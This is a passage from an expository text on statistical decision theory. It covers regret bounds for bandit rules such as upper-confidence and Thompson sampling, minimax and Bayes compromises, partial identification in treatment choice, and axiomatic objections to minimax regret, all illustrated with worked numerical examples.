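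In the cash-transfer example, the programme has an unknown effect θ per household, and the other option always yields zero. If θ is negative, regret is |θ| times the number of households that receive the programme. If θ is positive, regret is θ times the number that do not. Suppose there are 10,000 households and the standard deviation σ of their outcomes is $1,000.

### Three growth rates

The lowest achievable worst-case regret grows like √T. If the gap between two options is Δ, a planner needs roughly σ²/Δ² observations to detect it, which adds about σ²/Δ of regret, so larger gaps lead to less regret. But when Δ is below about σ/√T, even T observations are too few, and the planner may choose wrongly for a large share of the households. Regret is then at most ΔT. The two expressions are equal at a gap of σ/√T, where each is σ√T. Regret therefore peaks at intermediate gaps, for the same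 reason as in a fixed sample.

In any one state, regret can grow much more slowly. Lai and Robbins proved that it must grow at least in proportion to log T, and for normal payoffs their bound is

R_T(θ) ≥ about Σ (2σ²/Δ_a) × log T

The bound applies to rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every state. Without this condition, the rule "never adopt" would be a counterexample, because it has no regret when the programme is harmful.

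The logarithm comes from the need to guard against abandoning a beneficial programme. Suppose the programme loses Δ per household and the planner abandons it after m households. If the programme were instead slightly beneficial, equally discouraging results would still occur with probability roughly e^(−mΔ²/2σ²), and the misled planner would lose the benefit for almost all T households. If m is a fixed fraction below (2σ²/Δ²) log T, this probability is so far above 1/T that regret in the beneficial state grows like a power of T. To avoid this, the planner has to give the programme to about (2σ²/Δ²) log T households, losing Δ on each.

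Bayes regret grows like (log T)² if the prior is smooth. A good rule loses about (2σ²/Δ) log(TΔ²/σ²) when the programme does harm of size Δ, as long as Δ is well above σ/√T. Averaging this over a prior with density π(0) at zero gives

∫ (2σ²/Δ) log(TΔ²/σ²) π(0) dΔ ≈ ½ π(0) σ² (log T)²

with the integral running from σ/√T to σ. The second logarithm comes from the near ties, because the cost of 1/Δ gives similar weight to every order of magnitude of Δ. If the planner could learn from every household, treated or not, regret on household n would be about π(0)σ²/(2n), by the formula in the previous section, and the total would be ½π(0)σ² log T. Having to use the programme in order to learn about it thus multiplies the Bayes regret by log T.

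In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai (1987) proposed rules that are asymptotically optimal under both Bayesian and fixed-state criteria. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* that Lai's (log T)² result for Bayes regret covers payoff distributions with one unknown parameter per option, such as yes-or-no outcomes. The constant depends on the prior density at the points where an option ties with the best of the others, so a prior that excludes near ties reduces (log T)² to log T. Lai's result holds only in the limit as T grows, whereas Atsidakou and colleagues proved the first logarithmic upper bounds on Bayes regret that hold at a finite T.

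### Upper-confidence rules

An upper-confidence rule favours options that might still turn out to be good. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a common version works like this:

1. Try every option once.
2. Give each option a score, its average payoff so far plus a bonus of √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the planner has used it.
3. Use the option with the highest score, record the payoff and return to step 2.

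Suppose a hospital will treat 1,000 patients. So far 48 of 80 patients have recovered on drug A and 10 of 20 on drug B. An upper confidence bound rule scores each drug by adding √(2 ln 1000 / n) to its observed recovery rate, where n is the number of patients who have received it. The scores are 0.60 + 0.42 = 1.02 for A and 0.50 + 0.83 = 1.33 for B, so the next patient gets B, even though its recovery rate is lower.

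The logarithmic guarantee holds because, with high probability, every average stays within its bonus of the true mean. The best option then always scores at least its true mean, while an inferior option scores at most its true mean plus twice its bonus. The planner can therefore choose the inferior option only while twice the bonus is at least Δ, which means n ≤ 8 log T / Δ². Multiplying this count by Δ gives a regret of about 8 log T / Δ for each inferior option, the bound in *Bandit theory part I* (2016). Refinements can reduce the 8 to ½, the lowest possible value, according to the same lecture notes. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that, for normal payoffs, Lai's 1987 version also matches the Lai–Robbins constant. In that version, the bonus shrinks faster as data on an option accumulate.

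The worst-case guarantee follows from the fixed-state one. With two options, regret is also at most ΔT, and the smaller of ΔT and 8 log T / Δ is never more than √(8T log T). This bound is within a logarithmic factor of the best rate, and a modified bonus removes that factor.

Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev (2018), in *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation*, extend the method to planners who care about inequality, poverty or a quantile instead of the average. They allow the number of people, T, to be unknown in advance, as when workers become unemployed over the course of a year. With K treatments, the method's worst-case regret is at most of order √(KT log T). They also prove that worst-case regret is proportional to T for a planner who ignores characteristics that affect which treatment is best for a person.

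### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the planner uses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the prior and the data. Nobody has to calculate that probability:

1. Update the prior on each option's mean payoff with the data so far.
2. Draw one value at random for each option from the updated distributions.
3. Use the option with the highest draw, record the payoff and return to step 1.

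With uniform priors on the two recovery rates, the probability that drug B is better than A is about 20%, so Thompson sampling gives the next patient B with that probability. The upper-confidence rule always gives the next patient B.

Most proofs about its Bayes regret use an idea from Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy. Given the data, the option the planner uses, A, and the truly best option, A*, have the same probability distribution. Let U be any upper-confidence score calculated from the data. Then U(A) and U(A*) have the same expected value, and the expected regret of one choice is

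E[μ(A*) − U(A*)] + E[U(A) − μ(A)]

The first term is at most about zero because a score rarely falls below the true mean. The second is at most about twice the bonus of the option used. The bonuses shrink like 1/√n, so their sum over T choices is of order √(KT log T). The argument works for any prior, but only if the planner uses the same prior that defines the Bayes regret.

The table below compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and factors that depend on the number of options. The Thompson sampling row assumes a standard prior that puts some weight on every state.

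| Rule | One fixed state | Worst case | Smooth prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | log T | √T | (log T)² |
| Upper-confidence rule above | log T | √(T log T) | (log T)² |
| Thompson sampling | log T | √T, up to logarithms | (log T)² |

The upper-confidence rule achieves prior expected regret of order (log T)² without using a prior. Bayesian versions, which compute the score from the updated prior, have an advantage at finite horizons that disappears as T goes to infinity. Atsidakou and colleagues show that their bound for such a rule improves as the prior becomes more concentrated, while the bound for the ordinary rule hardly changes.

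### From every prior to the worst case

Suppose that for every prior, the planner has some rule with a Bayes regret of at most B. The game argument for fixed samples then gives a worst-case guarantee. When the minimax theorem holds, it does not matter whether Nature or the planner moves first, so

min over rules of max over states of R_T(θ) = max over priors of min over rules of Bayes regret ≤ B

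So a single rule has regret of at most B in every state. Thompson sampling has a Bayes regret of order √(KT log T) under any prior, so some rule also has a worst-case regret of that order.

That rule need not be Thompson sampling with the planner's own prior. A planner who is certain that the programme does harm never tries it. Bayes regret is zero under that prior, but regret is θT if the programme has a positive effect θ. The minimax theorem guarantees that a rule that works in every state exists, but finding it requires solving the game.

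### Optimal policies in a large-sample limit

Adusumilli (2021), in *Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments*, solves the bandit problem numerically. Many rules achieve the best regret rates, so Adusumilli compares them using local asymptotics, in which effects are comparable in size to σ/√T. Adusumilli puts the prior on the rescaled effect so that the prior still matters as T grows.

In this limit, the planner in the household example needs only three numbers at any time: the share of households already decided, the share that received the programme and the running total of recipients' outcomes. Working backwards from the last household gives a differential equation for the lowest achievable Bayes regret, which a computer can solve. The optimal policy is to give out the programme while the running total is above a cut-off. Early on, the cut-off is below zero, so the planner continues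 despite somewhat disappointing results, because many remaining households can benefit from what the planner learns. The cut-off rises as fewer households remain. A planner who stops never restarts, since no new data arrive.

Thompson sampling generally has about twice the Bayes regret of the optimal policy. If the programme looks beneficial so far, giving it to the next household is best both for that household and for learning, but under Thompson sampling the planner still sometimes withholds it. Modifying Thompson sampling so that the planner always gives out the programme in this case cuts its regret by 15–20%. MOSS, an upper-confidence rule, comes close to the optimum if the planner tunes its bonus to the prior, but with its standard settings it does worse than Thompson sampling.

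Adusumilli finds that the least favourable prior puts a probability of 58.5% on an effect of −2.5σ/√T and 41.5% on an effect of 1.7σ/√T. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.373σ√T. In the example, the minimax planner acts as if the programme either loses $25 per household or gains $17, and total regret is at most $37,300, or $3.73 per household. A trial fixed at 1,000 households would cost $100,000 if the programme lost $100 per household, because the planner could not stop early.

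These figures show that growth rates can be misleading. For a loss of $100 per household, the Lai–Robbins formula gives $184,000, nearly five times the minimax planner's maximum regret in any state. The formula describes very large T and applies only to rules whose regret grows slowly in every state. The minimax planner abandons the programme once the running total has fallen by a fixed multiple of σ√T, so regret grows like √T even when the programme is plainly harmful. The two figures are equal at about half a million households, and beyond that the Lai–Robbins figure is smaller.

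The formula ½π(0)σ²(log T)² also overestimates Bayes regret. For a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of $100, it gives $169,000, but the lowest achievable Bayes regret cannot exceed the minimax value of $37,300 under any prior. This supports Adusumilli's choice to rescale the prior.

### The price of randomising

Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits*, calculate the exact prior expected regret of Thompson sampling for a problem in which the planner chooses each round among a few new candidates, such as news articles to recommend. Each candidate has d randomly drawn characteristics, and its expected payoff is a weighted sum of them. The d weights are unknown and have independent normal priors. The number d is very large, and the number of rounds is proportional to it.

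To a first approximation, the planner learns equally fast under every policy, because choosing one candidate out of a few random ones hardly changes what the planner finds out about thousands of weights. Exploration therefore gains too little information to justify giving up expected payoff, and the greedy policy, which chooses the candidate with the highest expected payoff, has the lowest possible Bayes regret to first order.

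Let q be the correlation between the planner's estimated weights and the true ones. The greedy policy's regret, as a share of the regret from choosing at random, is 1 − q. In Thompson sampling, the planner ranks the candidates by a random draw of the weights instead. The draw varies around the estimate as much as the truth does, so its correlation with the truth is only q², and regret is 1 − q² = (1 − q)(1 + q). Thompson sampling therefore has 1 + q times the regret of the greedy policy. These are the results when the noise in each payoff has the same variance as the true payoffs of the candidates:

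| Rounds per unknown weight | Correlation q | Greedy regret | Thompson regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 38% | 62% | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 13% | 24% | 1.87 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 5% | 10% | 1.95 |

The ratio approaches 2 as the planner learns. Over all ten rounds per weight, the total regret of Thompson sampling is 68% higher.

The result depends on having new, random candidates in every round. In the drug example, the hospital has the same two options for every patient, so a greedy planner could abandon the better drug after a few unlucky results and never learn that it was better. Singhvi and colleagues do not suggest that Thompson sampling is worse in general.

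### Regret against an ideal payoff of 1

Greedy choices can also work with a fixed list of options if the list is long and many of the options are good. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, study m options with yes-or-no payoffs. Under the prior, the chance that an option's success rate exceeds 1 − ε is proportional to ε, as it is under a uniform prior. A planner who tries every option once and then always uses the one with the best average has a Bayes regret over T rounds of order m + T/m, up to logarithms. With m = √T, this is of order √T. The planner may drop an excellent option after an unlucky start, but others are almost as good.

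They prove the same rate for a policy in which the planner chooses at random but increasingly favours options with higher averages. They study it as a simplified model of how developers train language models on tasks with automatically checkable answers. With only a few options, the same kind of policy can have regret proportional to T.

Their proofs use a convenient substitute for regret, the shortfall from a payoff of 1 in every round. If μ* is the success rate of the best option on the list, then

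shortfall from 1 = regret + T(1 − μ*)

A rule's shortfall is its expected number of failures, which equals its regret plus the failures expected from always using the best option. With 100 options, a uniform prior on each option's success rate and 10,000 rounds, this extra term averages 99, so even a planner who always used the best option would have an average shortfall of 99. The term is the same for every rule, so rankings by prior average stay the same, but ratios change. Two rules with average regrets of 100 and 200 have average shortfalls of 199 and 299, so the second seems only about 50% worse. Shortfall is useless for worst-case comparisons, because if every option always fails, every rule's shortfall equals the number of rounds.

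### Impatience and wrong priors

With a fixed sample, more data usually corrects a poor prior. In a bandit problem the prior also affects which data the planner collects, so an error can last indefinitely.

Suppose a commuter knows that the train is late half the time and has never taken the bus. She has a uniform prior for the probability that a bus is late, and she values each trip at a fraction β of the one before it. She initially expects the bus to be late as often as the train, so trying it once adds no expected delay. If that bus is late, her estimate rises to 2/3, and a second ride would add 1/6 of a delay on average. Even learning the bus's true reliability would save her an average of only 1/24 of a delay per trip, or a discounted total of β/(1 − β) × 1/24 over all later trips. If β is below 0.8, which is like expecting to make fewer than five trips, this total is less than 1/6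 and she never takes the bus again. Her prior is reasonable and her choices are optimal given her impatience, but if buses are actually late only 10% of the time, she gives up on them with a probability of 10–11% and then has an average of 0.4 more delays per trip for as long as she travels.

A pessimistic prior makes matters worse. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, give an example in which the commuter's prior for the probability of a delay has density 3p², with a mean of 3/4, and note that she never tries the new route if β is below 1/3. In fact, she never tries it unless β is at least 16/17, or about 17 expected trips, because the first try lowers her expected payoff by 1/4 and even perfect information would raise it by only 1/64 per trip. Under her own prior, her expected regret from never trying the route is only 1/64 per trip. If the new route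 is never delayed, her regret is 1/2 per trip, and she cannot learn this by taking the old route. Refusing to try an option can therefore have low prior expected regret but, over a long horizon, nearly the highest possible worst-case regret.

Patience solves the problem for many priors. Fudenberg and He prove that as β approaches 1, the Bayesian planner's regret per period goes to zero uniformly over the truth, so that even the state with the highest regret has almost none. This is much stronger than saying that average regret vanishes, since regret could stay high in states with little prior weight. The theorem requires two things:

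- Each option has finitely many possible outcomes.
- The prior has a density that stays within fixed positive multiples of a product of Dirichlet distributions, which generalise the beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

Uniform priors and the pessimistic commuter's prior both satisfy the theorem's condition on the prior, and beliefs about different options may be correlated. The proof first compares the optimal policy with one that tries every option many times and then settles on the best average. A patient planner loses little per period with the second policy, and the optimal policy loses no more on average over the planner's beliefs. The condition on the prior ensures that, with high probability, these beliefs always keep some weight near the truth, which lets Fudenberg and He apply the bound to the true state. They do not obtain a sharp rate, so the theorem gives little guidance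 on how patient the planner must be.

The condition on the prior excludes lumps of probability on single states, and another of their examples shows why. Option A and option B can each pay 0, ½ or 1. The planner gives 90% probability to one state, in which A always pays ½ and B always pays 0, and spreads the other 10% evenly over all the possibilities. In fact, A always pays ½ and B always pays 1. The planner sees no hurry to test B, because any payment from A other than ½ would rule out the pessimistic state and make B worth trying. But A never pays anything else. After ten payments of ½, the probability of the other possibilities has fallen from 10% to 0.2%, and the planner keeps choosing A forever, however patient. If the planner had treated the two options as independent, payments from A would have carried no information about B, so the planner would have had no reason to wait for them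 before testing B.

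## Theory for a prior that is only partly trusted

A planner may have a prior that is better than nothing and still not trust it enough to bet everything on it. In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise for this situation. The planner first decides how much worst-case regret to tolerate, and then uses the rule with the lowest prior expected regret among those that stay within the limit:

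minimise r(δ, π) subject to W(δ) ≤ C

Hodges and Lehmann called the result a restricted Bayes solution. The cap C must be at least the minimax value, because no rule has a lower worst-case risk. They used risk, Wald's term for expected loss, which equals regret whenever someone who knew the truth would lose nothing.

### Choosing a cap or choosing a weight

Hodges and Lehmann illustrated the method with binomial data (counts of successes). The earlier trial with one patient is the smallest case. Suppose the standard treatment cures 25% of patients and the planner has a uniform prior for the new treatment's cure rate. Even if the trial patient does not recover, the planner expects the new treatment to cure 1/3 of patients, so the Bayes rule is to adopt it whatever the trial's result.

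| Chance of adopting after a failure | Prior expected regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (minimax regret) | 0.058 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.15 |
| 1 (Bayes) | 0.031 | 0.25 |

In all three rows, the worst state is one in which the treatment never works. A planner who can tolerate a worst-case regret of 0.15 should adopt the treatment with probability 0.6 after a failure.

Instead of setting a cap, the planner could minimise a weighted sum of the two criteria:

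λ × r(δ, π) + (1 − λ) × W(δ)

Any rule that minimises this sum is a restricted Bayes rule, with its own worst-case regret as the cap. If another rule had lower expected regret and no higher worst-case regret, its sum would be lower too.

Conversely, each point on the trade-off curve minimises the weighted sum for some λ, because the curve is convex. A planner can toss a fair coin before seeing the data to choose between any two rules. The planner's expected regret is then exactly halfway between those of the two rules. The worst-case regret is at most halfway, and usually less, because the two rules tend to have different worst states. So the curve, which plots the lowest expected regret achievable under each cap on worst-case regret, never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

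In the one-patient trial, the curve is a straight line between the minimax-regret rule and the Bayes rule. A planner who uses weights will choose the minimax-regret rule if λ is below 6/7 and the Bayes rule if it is above. At exactly 6/7, all the rules on the line tie. A planner who wants a worst-case regret of 0.15 therefore has to set a cap on worst-case regret instead of using weights.

### The trade-off in the normal example

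For the pessimistic planner (prior mean −0.5, standard deviation 0.5), the Bayes cut-off is 2 standard errors and the minimax-regret cut-off is 0. The planner needs to consider only the cut-offs between these two, because for any other kind of rule, some cut-off rule has no more regret in any state.

| Adopt if X exceeds | Prior expected regret | Worst-case regret | Share of the Bayes rule's gain | Share of its added worst-case regret | λ |
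|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 or less |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.31 | 60% | 16% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 89% | 38% | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.042 | 0.76 | 98% | 67% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 1.05 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

A cut-off of 1 gives the planner almost nine tenths of the Bayes rule's advantage with less than two fifths of its extra worst-case regret. Raising the cut-off from 1.5 to 2 reduces expected regret by only 0.001 but raises worst-case regret by 0.3. Tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme rules is a poor compromise. It has a worst-case regret of 0.51 and an expected regret of 0.088, compared with an expected regret of 0.050 for the cut-off of 1.

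The last column gives the weight at which a planner minimising the weighted sum would choose each cut-off. The weight can be read as the probability λ that the planner's prior is right, assuming that the state is otherwise the one with the highest regret. A planner who chooses a cut-off of 1 allows a 6% chance that the prior is wrong in this way. A planner who trusts the prior less than 64% should ignore it and adopt whenever X is positive.

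### A guarantee for mixed rules

Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove a general guarantee for one such compromise. Their planner has a prior that is symmetric about zero and can either decide immediately or pay for a follow-up study first. Because of the symmetry, the final decision always follows the sign of the evidence, so the prior affects only whether to run the follow-up. The Bayes rule and the minimax-regret rule both decide immediately if the estimate is far enough from zero, but they usually have different cutoffs.

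The compromise is to average the two significance levels, with weight λ on the Bayesian one. Suppose the minimax-regret planner decides immediately when the estimate is at least 1 standard error from zero, a two-sided level of 32%, and the Bayesian requires 1.64 standard errors, a level of 10%. With λ = 1/2 the level is 21%, which corresponds to 1.26 standard errors. Epanomeritakis and Viviano prove that this kind of rule

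- achieves at least a fraction λ of the reduction in prior expected regret that the Bayes rule offers over the minimax-regret rule, and
- incurs at most a fraction λ of the Bayes rule's additional worst-case regret.

The same recipe works in the adopt-or-reject problem, even for a prior that is not symmetric. As the significance level rises, the chance of adopting a beneficial policy increases at a decreasing rate, and the chance of adopting a harmful one increases at an increasing rate. In every state, regret at an intermediate level is therefore no higher than the weighted average of the regrets at the two ends. The same holds for prior expected regret and worst-case regret. For the pessimistic planner, the one-sided levels are 50% and 2.3%. Averaging them equally gives 26%, a cut-off of 0.64, which achieves 70% of the gain for 22% of the added worst-case regret. The guarantee is only for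 half of the gain at no more than half of the added regret, so it can be quite loose. The planner must also still choose λ.

### Several priors instead of one

A planner who doubts a prior could also keep several in play. Let Γ be a set of priors, and judge each rule by its highest expected regret under any of them:

W_Γ(δ) = max over π in Γ of r(δ, π)

Γ-minimax regret, which statisticians also call robust Bayes, judges a decision rule by its highest prior expected regret over a set Γ of priors. If Γ contains one prior, this is the prior expected regret under that prior. If Γ contains every possible prior, it is worst-case regret, because one of those priors puts all its weight on the state where the rule's regret is highest.

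Hodges and Lehmann's weighted sum also fits this definition. If Γ consists of all mixtures that put weight λ on the planner's prior and 1 − λ on any other distribution, the highest expected regret over Γ is λ × r(δ, π) + (1 − λ) × W(δ).

Suppose instead that the pessimistic planner is confident that the prior is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, but thinks its mean could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0. The Bayes cut-off is 2 for the lowest mean, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the highest. But the rule with the lowest maximum regret over this set of priors has a cut-off of about 0.11, close to the cut-off of 0 for a planner who ignores the prior.

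This is because, with a trial of this size, even the best rule has an expected regret of 0.110 when the prior mean is 0, compared with 0.041 when it is −0.5. The maximum over the set of priors cannot be below 0.110, so the rule has to be nearly optimal for a mean of 0. This criterion gives most influence to the prior that makes the decision hardest, which need not be the one the planner finds most plausible.

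### Weighting priors by how well they predict

If a planner with a set of priors updates each one separately when evidence arrives, a prior that predicted the evidence badly has as much influence as one that predicted it well. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, propose giving each prior a weight between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies each prior's expected regret by its weight before taking the maximum. When evidence arrives, the planner multiplies each weight by the probability that the prior gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

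In one example, a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. Depending on the height of the stairs, the fall has broken either one cupcake, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client will not. The robot can carry on, go back for new cupcakes, or open the container and count the broken ones, which costs 4,999 and always leads to the right choice.

| Option | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken |
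|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 |
| Count | 4,999 | 4,999 |

Without evidence, counting has the lowest worst-case regret. If a passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the probability of this is 0.90 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Dividing both by 0.90 gives weights of 1 and 0.39. Carrying on now has a maximum weighted regret of about 3,900, compared with 4,999 for counting.

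The evidence needed to justify carrying on depends heavily on the method. With a single prior that gives the two possibilities equal odds, one intact cupcake is enough, because counting was initially ahead by only one unit. Likelihood weights require 74 intact cupcakes, and an unweighted set requires 991, the number at which ten broken cupcakes becomes impossible. The weighted method seems the most sensible of the three here, since the even odds came from ignorance and someone who had heard about 990 intact cupcakes would hardly insist on counting.

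If the observations come from a fixed probability distribution, the weight of the prior closest to it tends to 1 and the other weights tend to 0. Minimising weighted regret then approaches maximising expected payoff. However, two hypotheses that give the data the same probability keep the same relative weights for ever.

### Questions that more data cannot settle

This problem is common in practice. Economists call a quantity partially identified if even an unlimited sample would narrow it only to a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes partial identification from statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows. His simplest example is missing data, where a larger survey also has more people who did not answer, so a range remains.

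Suppose that a trial of a new treatment loses track of 10% of its patients and that 60% of the others recover. The recovery rate for all patients is 54% if none of the missing ones recovered and 64% if all of them did. If the standard treatment cures 60%, making the trial larger will not show which treatment is better.

Adopting the new treatment for everyone then has a worst-case regret of 0.06, and rejecting it has one of 0.04. Manski shows that a planner who can divide the population does better by giving some people each treatment. Let L and U be the lowest and highest possible average outcomes of treatments A and B. If either could be the better one, the minimax-regret fraction to assign to B is

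(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

Here A is the standard treatment, so the fraction assigned to the new treatment is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 40%. Worst-case regret is 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 if the standard treatment is better and 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 if the new one is.

A planner with a single prior must have a belief about the missing patients, and that belief determines whether the planner adopts the new treatment. If the planner expects half of them to have recovered, the new treatment's expected recovery rate is 59% and the planner rejects it. If the planner expects 70%, the rate is 61% and the planner adopts it. Many researchers assume that the missing patients resemble the others, which Manski thinks is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

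Stronger assumptions can narrow the range when more data cannot. In another of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians show that their patients' survival probabilities are between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1, respectively. If all three groups of patients have the same survival probability, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's range is the narrowest but does not affect the answer. Manski warns that the stronger the assumption, the less credible the conclusion.

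### When a larger trial increases worst-case regret

The planner who has a trial from one region and must decide for another is now considering the cash-transfer programme. The average effects in the two regions may differ by up to $50 per household in either direction. Outcomes have a standard deviation of $1,000, so a trial with 100 households gives a standard error of $100. The table shows how worst-case regret changes with trial size.

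| Households in the trial | Lowest possible, same region | Lowest possible, other region | "Adopt if X > 0", other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $34 | $47 | $47 |
| 100 | $17 | $31 | $31 |
| 400 | $8.50 | $25 | $25 |
| 10,000 | $1.70 | $25 | $34 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.17 | $25 | $47 |

No trial can reduce worst-case regret below $25, half the largest possible difference between the regions. The worst-case regret of "adopt if X is positive" starts to rise again once the trial exceeds about 630 households. With a million households, the planner will almost certainly reject the programme if its effect in the trial region is −$2.40, although its effect in the other region could be as high as $47.60. In a small trial, the sign of the estimate depends partly on chance, so following it hedges the decision much as randomising would. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas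 Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) credits Manski with the observation that sampling error can help a planner who is not allowed to randomise.

At about 630 households the largest possible difference between the regions, k, reaches 1.25 standard errors, the point beyond which infinitely many rules tie for the lowest worst-case regret. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, give one of them, which is to treat a fraction

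Φ(X / √(2k²/π − σ²))

of the population, where σ is the standard error. With 10,000 households, the rule that randomises least often, from Montiel Olea and colleagues' 2023 paper, treats nobody if X is below about −$50, everybody if X is above about $50, and a fraction that rises in a straight line in between. At an estimate of $20, both rules treat 70% of households. At $60, the formula above still withholds the programme from 6% of them, which is hard to justify when the effect is very likely positive in both regions.

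These two rules have the same worst-case regret because it is determined by the hardest state, in which the effect in the trial region is zero. Neither is dominated, because the 2023 paper proves that under partial identification every rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Even "adopt if X is negative" is admissible. For a range of effects in the trial region, the effect in the other region could be positive or negative, so any change in how often the planner adopts increases regret in one of the two cases.

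Large-sample theory needs adjusting for the same reason. If the sample grows while the difference stays fixed, sampling error disappears in the limit and too many rules tie. Montiel Olea and colleagues let the possible difference shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that it stays comparable to the standard error, and obtain the same solution as in the normal example. They intend this for planners who think the two sources of uncertainty matter about equally. For a dataset so large that only the difference between regions matters, they recommend acting as if the estimate were exact.

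### One prior for what the data can reveal

With a single prior, the planner's beliefs about the difference between the regions affect the decision however large the trial is. Suppose one planner expects the programme to do $20 better in the other region than in the trial region, and another expects it to do $20 worse. After a very large trial, the first adopts the programme if the estimate exceeds −$20 and the second only if it exceeds $20, and more data would not narrow this gap.

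With a set of priors, a planner can use one prior for the effect in the trial region, which the data will correct if it is wrong, and every possible prior for the difference between the regions. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues work out a simple case in which the effect in the trial region is either +m or −m, with equal probability. If m is $25, "adopt if X is positive" is the best rule for trials of up to about 730 households, compared with 630 for a planner with no prior. If m is $50 or more, the difference between the regions cannot reverse the sign of the effect, so the rule is best for a trial of any size. The prior helps to the extent that it rules out near-zero effects in the trial region, where hedging matters most. The recommendation can also depend on whether the planner takes the worst case over the set of priors before or after seeing the data.

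Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, take the worst case after seeing the data. For each value of the quantities the data can reveal, the planner finds the largest regret from adopting and from rejecting. The planner then averages each of these over the remaining uncertainty about those quantities and picks the action with the lower average. Christensen and colleagues do not consider splitting the population between the two actions.

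This can give a different answer from plugging in the estimates. Suppose the effect of a policy cannot be below −1, and trials in two neighbouring regions each set a ceiling on it. The estimate of each ceiling is 1.2, with a standard error of 1. A planner who treats the estimates as exact adopts the policy, because the maximum regret is 1.2 from rejecting and 1 from adopting. But the effect has to be below both ceilings, and the lower of two uncertain numbers is on average lower than either. Averaged over this uncertainty, the maximum regret from rejecting is only 0.74, so the planner should reject. Christensen and colleagues prove that, by their criterion, any rule that behaves differently from theirs in large samples is suboptimal, and this can include plug-in rules when the limits on the effect come from several estimates.

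They apply both methods to the question of whether to offer job training to young men and young women in Germany in 2010, using 14 randomised trials from various countries. The methods disagree for some groups. To use the trials, they have to assume that the effects in two populations differ by at most a constant times the distance between the populations, measured by characteristics such as age, sex and unemployment. An earlier study had set the constant at 0.025, but under that assumption no effect for the German groups was compatible with all 14 estimates, so they raise it to 0.25. Trials elsewhere can show that an assumed limit is too tight, but they cannot show that 0.25 is loose enough for Germany.

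## Arguments from principles of rational choice

A planner can also judge a criterion by the choices it implies in other problems. Economists state conditions on how one choice should relate to another, called axioms, and prove which criteria satisfy them. Worst-case regret violates two plausible principles. One is that adding an option nobody then chooses should not change the choice. The other is that a plan made before the data arrive should still seem right to the planner afterwards. Prior expected regret satisfies both, but only for someone who has a prior, and there are good arguments against requiring one.

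### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose there are two states, the planner knows what each option pays in each of them, and randomising is impossible.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst-case regret, A and B available | Worst-case regret, all three available | Average payoff, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 0 | 9 | – | 8 | 4.5 |

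When only A and B are available, the best payoffs are 8 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. A planner who minimises worst-case regret chooses A. Adding option C raises the best payoff in state 2 to 9, so A's regret there becomes 7. The planner then switches from A to B, even though C has the highest worst-case regret of the three. A planner who minimises expected regret with equal prior weights on the two states chooses A both times, because adding C raises the expected regret of A and B by the same amount.

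Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option can change how worst-case regret ranks the others. An official who prefers B to A could then get B chosen by adding a suitable C to the shortlist. Pairwise choices can also form a cycle. Suppose that across three states P yields 3, 1 and 0, Q yields 0, 3 and 1, and R yields 1, 0 and 3. When the options are compared in pairs, P has a lower worst-case regret than Q, Q than R, and R than P, each time 2 against 3. Someone who chose this way would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original option, having lost the fees.

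Randomising does not remove the problem. A planner who can randomise between A and B minimises worst-case regret by choosing A with probability 4/7. Adding an option that pays −10 in state 1 and 9 in state 2 leads the planner to choose B for certain, even though the new option is never used.

Defenders can reply that only some added options matter. Gulko and Leung (2015) explain in *Maximin Safety* that adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state leaves the regret of the other options unchanged. If C's payoff in state 2 were 4 instead of 9, the planner would keep choosing A. Likewise, the option of burning the money doesn't affect someone deciding how to spend $10 on lottery tickets. Real people's choices, however, can change when an inferior option is added. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of people offered $6 or a good pen took the pen, but 46% did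 when the offer also included an inferior pen.

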